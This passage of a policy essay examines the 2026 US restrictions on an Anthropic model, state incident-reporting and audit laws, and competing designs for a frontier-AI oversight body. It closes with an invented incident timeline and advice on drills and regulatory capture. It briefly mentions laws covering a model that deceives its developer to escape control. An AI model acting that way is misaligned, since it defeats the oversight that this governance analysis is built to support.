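Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger. A criminal in Ohio could use Amazon's method as easily as one in another country, but the order applied only to foreigners. It also stopped American criminals, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If Anthropic had checked passports, the order would have left the suspected weakness open to every American user while shutting out a British hospital's security team. A power to suspend a particular model or feature briefly would have addressed the danger more directly.

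The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In the week before, it had let Anthropic give Mythos to approved American organisations. By the time the restrictions ended, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects attempts to use the method. The classifier usually blocks the attempt and passes the user to a weaker model, but it also blocks some harmless requests. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The company also offered the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious such workarounds are.

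This scale is probably the most useful result, because it could become the standard that nobody had in June. But companies that sell models should not be the only ones to write it. They can describe what a workaround does, but deciding how serious it must be before a government withdraws a product requires judging how much risk is acceptable.

The restriction caused problems for people who had no part in the dispute. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security managers were now wary of relying on a model that could disappear from the world market. Foreign governments complained that the ban punished America's allies, and the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of *Financial Times* reporting. Others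 thought the restriction had at least ended quickly. Keven Knight of Talion, another security company, argued that the United States could not risk a longer one while China was advancing.

The government can also get what it wants by asking. When the White House wanted OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. A request is quick and avoids a legal fight. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse, and a request leaves nothing for a court to review. Anthropic wanted the new arrangements written into strong regulation that applied equally to its competitors. It had a commercial reason, since it was already carrying the burden, but equal rules would also protect the public better than a series of private deals.

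### Reporting and audits in American states

Some states now require developers to provide information that federal evaluators get only by agreement. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a stage about which most public bodies learn very little. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

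New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The faster deadline will help only with incidents that a company recognises at once. California's definition of an incident covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

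Illinois has added audits, which could help with this problem. An auditor who reads a sample of test records may notice something that the company dismissed, and can ask why nobody reported it. She would need access to the raw records instead of a summary of known incidents, and enough technical skill to recognise an odd connection in a log. Even then, she would usually arrive months after the event, so her findings would be more useful for improving the company's detection than for stopping the model that caused the trouble.

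## Drafting and testing an AI oversight body

In 2026, politicians, scholars and the heads of AI companies proposed several new bodies to oversee frontier models. Nearly all the proposals would have someone outside the company examine its models, but they differ on who should set the acceptable level of risk and who should be able to stop a model that exceeds it.

| Design | Who assesses | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who can stop a model |
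|---|---|---|---|
| British regulator, separate from UK AISI | UK AISI and independent verifiers | Ministers | The regulator |
| US agency modelled on aviation | Government or licensed private testers | Thresholds in law, not yet specified | The government, after a set process |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body's experts | The body, through its test protocol | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would bar a model from the US market |
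| Multimember commission | The commission | The commission, through its rules | The commission, by emergency order |
| Designated private verifiers | The verifiers | Mostly developers | Nobody new |
| Required audits without a new agency | Auditors hired by the company | Mostly developers | Nobody new |

### A regulator, an agency or a commission

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs conclude that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government". According to a summary by SCL, a British association for technology law, UK AISI would supply technical evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Developers would also have to report near misses, which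 might have covered the unexplained traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May.

The best argument for this design is that elected ministers would have to defend the level of risk they accept, while the institute's scientists could report bad news without having to defend a ban in court. Its main weakness is that a British regulator could suspend a service in Britain but could do little about a training run in California. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

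Separating the institute from the regulator also adds a handover between them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls instead for a single regulator to set policy, monitor companies and enforce the rules. This design would save time, but an unelected body might decide how much risk is acceptable. The government has accepted neither design. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that the prime minister had taken up many of his committee's principles, but Burnham's announcement did not include a power to stop a model.

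Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the US Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, he wants a federal agency like the FAA, with statutory power to block unsafe models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposed a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes this as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that under his proposal the government could also block training and internal use after a defined administrative process.

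The aviation model is attractive because every competitor has to satisfy the same authority before the public bears the risk. But Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race. Amodei's position is a good reason to check who would gain from each clause of the plan, though it does not make the plan wrong.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic floated to Congress would let the government act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an attack that could kill 50 people. Evaluators can sometimes show that a model would help an attacker, but they can rarely show that an attack is imminent. Under that standard of proof, the government might have the power to block a model but almost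 never be able to use it.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the American legal scholar Sunstein proposes a commission of perhaps five members. It could make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. Sunstein thinks several members would deliberate better and bring more points of view than a single head. An obvious objection is that five people deliberate slowly. To act faster, the commission could let one member on duty issue a temporary emergency order, and the full commission would then decide whether to extend it.

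### Industry bodies, private verifiers and audits

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. According to TechCentral, companies would at first submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States.

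Such a body could probably start sooner than a new federal agency and pay evaluators better. Companies would also know the tests in advance, which Anthropic did not when it received the export order in June. But the government could still use export controls whenever it disliked the result. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warned that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion".

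Funding is the more serious objection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but using only money from neutral sources to define "safe". This division is sensible, because paying for equipment teaches a company little about how to influence a verdict.

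California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets private organisations apply to the state for designation as independent verifiers of AI systems. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law does not require any developer to use a verifier. Customers and insurers might still demand verification, and a state can designate several verifiers more easily than it can build one large agency. But a developer with something to hide can decline verification, and a verifier that finds something alarming has no power to stop the model.

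Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 without creating a body to license the auditors. This approach needs little new bureaucracy and leaves less room for political patronage. But the company chooses its auditor, and an annual audit usually comes too late to affect a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that auditing whether a company has followed its own safety rules does not show that the rules are adequate.

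Khan also questions the need for private assessors at the frontier. Governments use them when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers, and a government team could examine those directly. Kalkar and colleagues focus more on the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI, where a model's effects depend on the setting. Private verifiers would make more sense there, because no single agency could visit them all.

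### Presidential control and the shortage of evaluators

In American law, an independent agency is one whose heads the president cannot dismiss merely for disagreeing with him. Sunstein writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to create an independent AI commission. A president could therefore dismiss a commissioner for stopping a favoured company's model or for refusing to stop one made by a critic.

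Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove commission members only for good cause. Nobody could enforce this promise, though breaking it might embarrass the president. Congress could also limit the commission's actions by requiring a written technical finding before each order and letting a court review it. Handing the work to a private standards body would help less than it seems, because the agency supervising that body would probably answer to the president too. States can protect their own officials from the president, but Congress might override their AI laws.

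The shortage of evaluators affects every country. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors. Many of these people know each other socially and hold similar views about which dangers matter, so two nominally independent teams may overlook the same thing. In Washington, the shortage has also had a political cause. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* relays reports that most CAISI staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos and could not even talk to other government agencies.

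More money would help to a limited extent. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. She expects more of it to go to salaries and secure facilities than to computing power. Hiring from AI companies is almost unavoidable, so evaluators would need to stay out of cases involving a recent employer and wait before taking a job with a company they had tested.

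Even an emergency service with only one evaluator on duty at a time needs at least five evaluators, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. A country with ten suitable specialists in cyberattacks would use half of them on this rota. Such a country would do better to put its specialists in one strong institute than to divide them among a regulator, a standards body and a dozen verifiers.

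### When the review runs out of time

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block anything. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan, who analysed the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this the point where a mandatory review becomes almost advisory. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and might later be liable for any severe harm. That could be enough for many risks, but liability after an epidemic would not reverse the harm. The review would also be weakest when the evaluator had the most work.

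Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has one team, which needs 20 days for each model. Three companies submit models on the same day.

| Arrangement | Reviews finish on day | Models the companies can release before the review ends |
|---|---|---|
| One team, 30-day limit | 20, 40 and 60 | Two |
| One team, 15-day extension | 20, 40 and 60 | One |
| Two teams, 30-day limit | 20, 20 and 40 | One |
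| Two teams, 15-day extension | 20, 20 and 40 | None |

Khan suggests matching the funding to the work or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. This example requires both. A company could also exploit the deadline by submitting its model in a busy month or supplying documents slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the evaluator has everything it needs, and the evaluator should have three days to list what is missing, so that it cannot keep postponing the start.

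OpenAI's deadline does solve a problem. If every release needed CAISI's approval and the government had ordered CAISI's staff to stop work, nobody could release anything. An administration could ban a model without giving reasons by leaving the review unfinished.

As with a hold, the default should differ for hosted and open-weight models. If the review deadline passes for a hosted model, the company could open it to a limited number of customers while testing continues. An open-weight model should stay unpublished, but a court or appeal panel should take over if the evaluator still doesn't respond. Congress should also build the evaluator before relying on its reviews. Khan warns that if a federal law cancels state rules before CAISI has working tests, neither system may protect anyone for years.

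### An illustrative arrangement

The following arrangement is an illustration with invented numbers. It keeps the British committee's design, except that the public institute that tests models can also stop an activity for 72 hours. This power could make companies less willing to cooperate, so the law would also have to guarantee access.

| Function | Who performs it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Company staff, monitoring software and outside evaluators based at the company | Anyone can call the institute directly, at any hour |
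| Assess | The public institute | A duty evaluator checks the finding, then a second team repeats the test |
| Warn | The institute | The same notice goes to a named executive and the regulator's duty commissioner, who must each acknowledge it within an hour |
| Set the acceptable risk | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | A published rule says how to weigh possible harm against the cost of delay |
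| Decide | The duty commissioner | The answer is due 24 hours after the institute's recommendation |
| Carry out | The company | An outside evaluator confirms that the activity has stopped |

To test an open-weight model, testers remove its safeguards, as an attacker could, and give it 20 standard tasks in a simulated power company network. Under the pre-agreed trigger, the duty evaluator must order a hold if the model completes at least five more tasks than the best model already available to download. The comparison model stays the same for a year so that the baseline does not rise with each release.

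No list of triggers will cover everything, so two senior evaluators can also order a hold based on another specific, repeatable finding. In either case, the institute has 48 hours to repeat the test and recommend what to do. The regulator then has 24 hours to answer, so the hold lasts 72 hours unless the regulator lifts it sooner with written reasons.

If the regulator does not respond, a hold on a hosted model expires, but a recommended delay in publishing a model's weights takes effect. After a week without a response, the appeal panel decides, so the regulator cannot block a model by ignoring it.

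The appeals panel consists of a judge and two technical experts with no recent ties to the industry. Either the company or the institute can appeal to it, and it must rule within five days. Any delay to publication stays in force until the panel rules. If the regulator refuses to delay publication, the company must still wait 24 hours so that the institute has time to appeal.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

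A company plans to publish a model's weights at 9 a.m. on Thursday. At 10 p.m. on Tuesday (hour 0), a test shows that the model without its safeguards completes 7 of the 20 attack tasks, while the comparison model completes one. The table shows what happens if the institute can order a hold, and what happens if it can only advise and the executive disagrees.

| Hour | With a 72-hour hold | With advice only |
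|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside evaluator at the company checks the log and calls the institute | The same |
| 3 | The duty evaluator orders a hold and notifies the executive and the commissioner | The duty evaluator advises the executive to wait and notifies the commissioner |
| 5 | The company has locked the files | The executive keeps the Thursday date because a competitor is about to publish |
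| 27 | A second team repeats the test, and the model completes 6 tasks | The same result does not change the executive's mind |
| 35 | The planned publication time passes | The company publishes the weights |
| 40 | The institute recommends a 60-day delay | The recommendation is five hours too late |
| 60 | The commissioner orders a 30-day delay | People around the world have had copies for 25 hours |

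When the oversight body could only advise, the executive had a usable warning more than 30 hours before publication. She heard it and disagreed, so a faster warning would not have helped. A more cautious executive would have postponed publication, making the hold unnecessary. The hold is useful when the person in charge is willing to take a risk that ministers have not accepted on everyone else's behalf.

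The commissioner's answer also differed from the institute's. Suppose a successful attack would do $5 billion of damage. A 30-day delay would cost $10 million and prevent 30 per cent of the expected harm, by giving power companies time to fix their software. A 60-day delay would cost $20 million and prevent 40 per cent. The table gives the harm prevented minus the cost of the delay.

| Probability of a successful attack | Net benefit of 30 days | Net benefit of 60 days |
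|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$2.5 million | −$10 million |
| 1.5% | $12.5 million | $10 million |
| 3% | $35 million | $40 million |

The institute thought 1.5 per cent most likely but could not rule out 3 per cent, and it based its recommendation on the higher figure. The ministers' rule is to use the most likely figure unless the damage could exceed $10 billion. The commissioner therefore ordered 30 days and published this reason. The institute could appeal, but it would have to argue about the evidence or the rule, not just say it preferred more caution.

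Now suppose the first result was wrong because someone had accidentally given the model a password. The second team finds that the model completes only two tasks. The institute lifts the hold at hour 27, eight hours before publication, so the company loses no time.

The timing was lucky. The duty evaluator needed three hours to order the hold, so a result that arrived an hour before publication would have been too late. The rules should require companies to finish these tests at least 72 hours before they publish any weights.

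An open-weight model also makes the case for a hold look unusually strong. With a hosted model, the company could have withdrawn access at hour 60, and outsiders would have had only 25 hours to misuse it. Relying on advice instead of a hold would then have been less dangerous. If nobody had run the test, neither would have made any difference.

### Testing whether it works

A well-designed arrangement may still fail because an executive's telephone number is out of date, so the regulator should run unannounced drills, including some at night and during holidays. Each drill should use a realistic finding and continue until the company has shown, on a copy of the system, that it can stop the activity. Auditors would time each stage separately, from detection to execution.

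A few successful drills do not prove much. If all 12 drills in a year succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It takes about 60 successes in a row to bring that figure down to 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the drills resemble real emergencies and do not influence each other, so a regulator should vary them.

The regulator should publish its handover delays, including the median and the slowest. An auditor should review warnings that the regulator returned as incomplete, since returning them would be an easy way to improve the figures. The figures must also include cases with no decision.

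A log of overrides should record every time somebody lifts a hold early, refuses a recommendation or orders a weaker measure. It should also record when managers at the institute prevent their own staff from ordering a hold. Each entry needs a name, a reason and the estimate the person relied on. A year later, an independent reviewer can add what people have since learned about the danger, without assuming that a harmless outcome proves the override was right.

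A hold counts as a false alarm if a repeat test fails to confirm the finding, but not just because no attack followed.

Missed alarms are harder to count because nobody noticed them. Auditors can reread a random sample of old test records, and they can plant invented but realistic results among the real ones. If evaluators catch 16 of 20 planted results, their detection rate is 80 per cent. If they also reported 40 real findings that year, there were roughly 50 to find, and they missed about ten. This estimate will be too low if the planted results are easier to spot than real ones, so people who have worked on subtle incidents should write the planted results.

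### Signs of failure

Capture means that the body has begun to serve the companies or politicians it is supposed to restrain. Khan considers control over measurement the most lasting source of influence, since whoever designs the test for a danger also decides what counts as dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the interests of a board's public members gradually change even though they still outnumber the industry's. Signs to look for include:

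- New tests measure mostly things that companies already do well.
- Evaluators often leave to work for companies they have recently tested.
- Overrides favour one company, or holds fall mainly on companies that have criticised the government.

Ritual compliance means following the procedure without letting it affect decisions. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He also complains that companies have let evaluators in without giving them all the access they promised. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If companies often withhold material and no verifier ever reports this, something is wrong. Other signs include:

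- A company gives the regulator one safety document and uses a different one internally.
- Replies to different warnings contain the same paragraphs.
- Every drill takes place on a weekday afternoon, and everybody passes.

Shifted responsibility is harder to notice because each person may be following the rules. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets companies use verification to support their defence in civil cases. This can reward real care, but a company may come to value the certificate more than the test. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability, which would reduce this temptation. Further signs include:

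- Executives answer questions about a release by saying that the evaluators approved it, although the evaluators tested only part of the system.
- The regulator adopts every recommendation unchanged, so that unelected evaluators are in effect setting the acceptable risk.
- Evaluators order a hold whenever they feel unsure, to avoid blame if something goes wrong.
- Ministers keep their rule on acceptable risk vague and criticise the regulator whichever way it decides.
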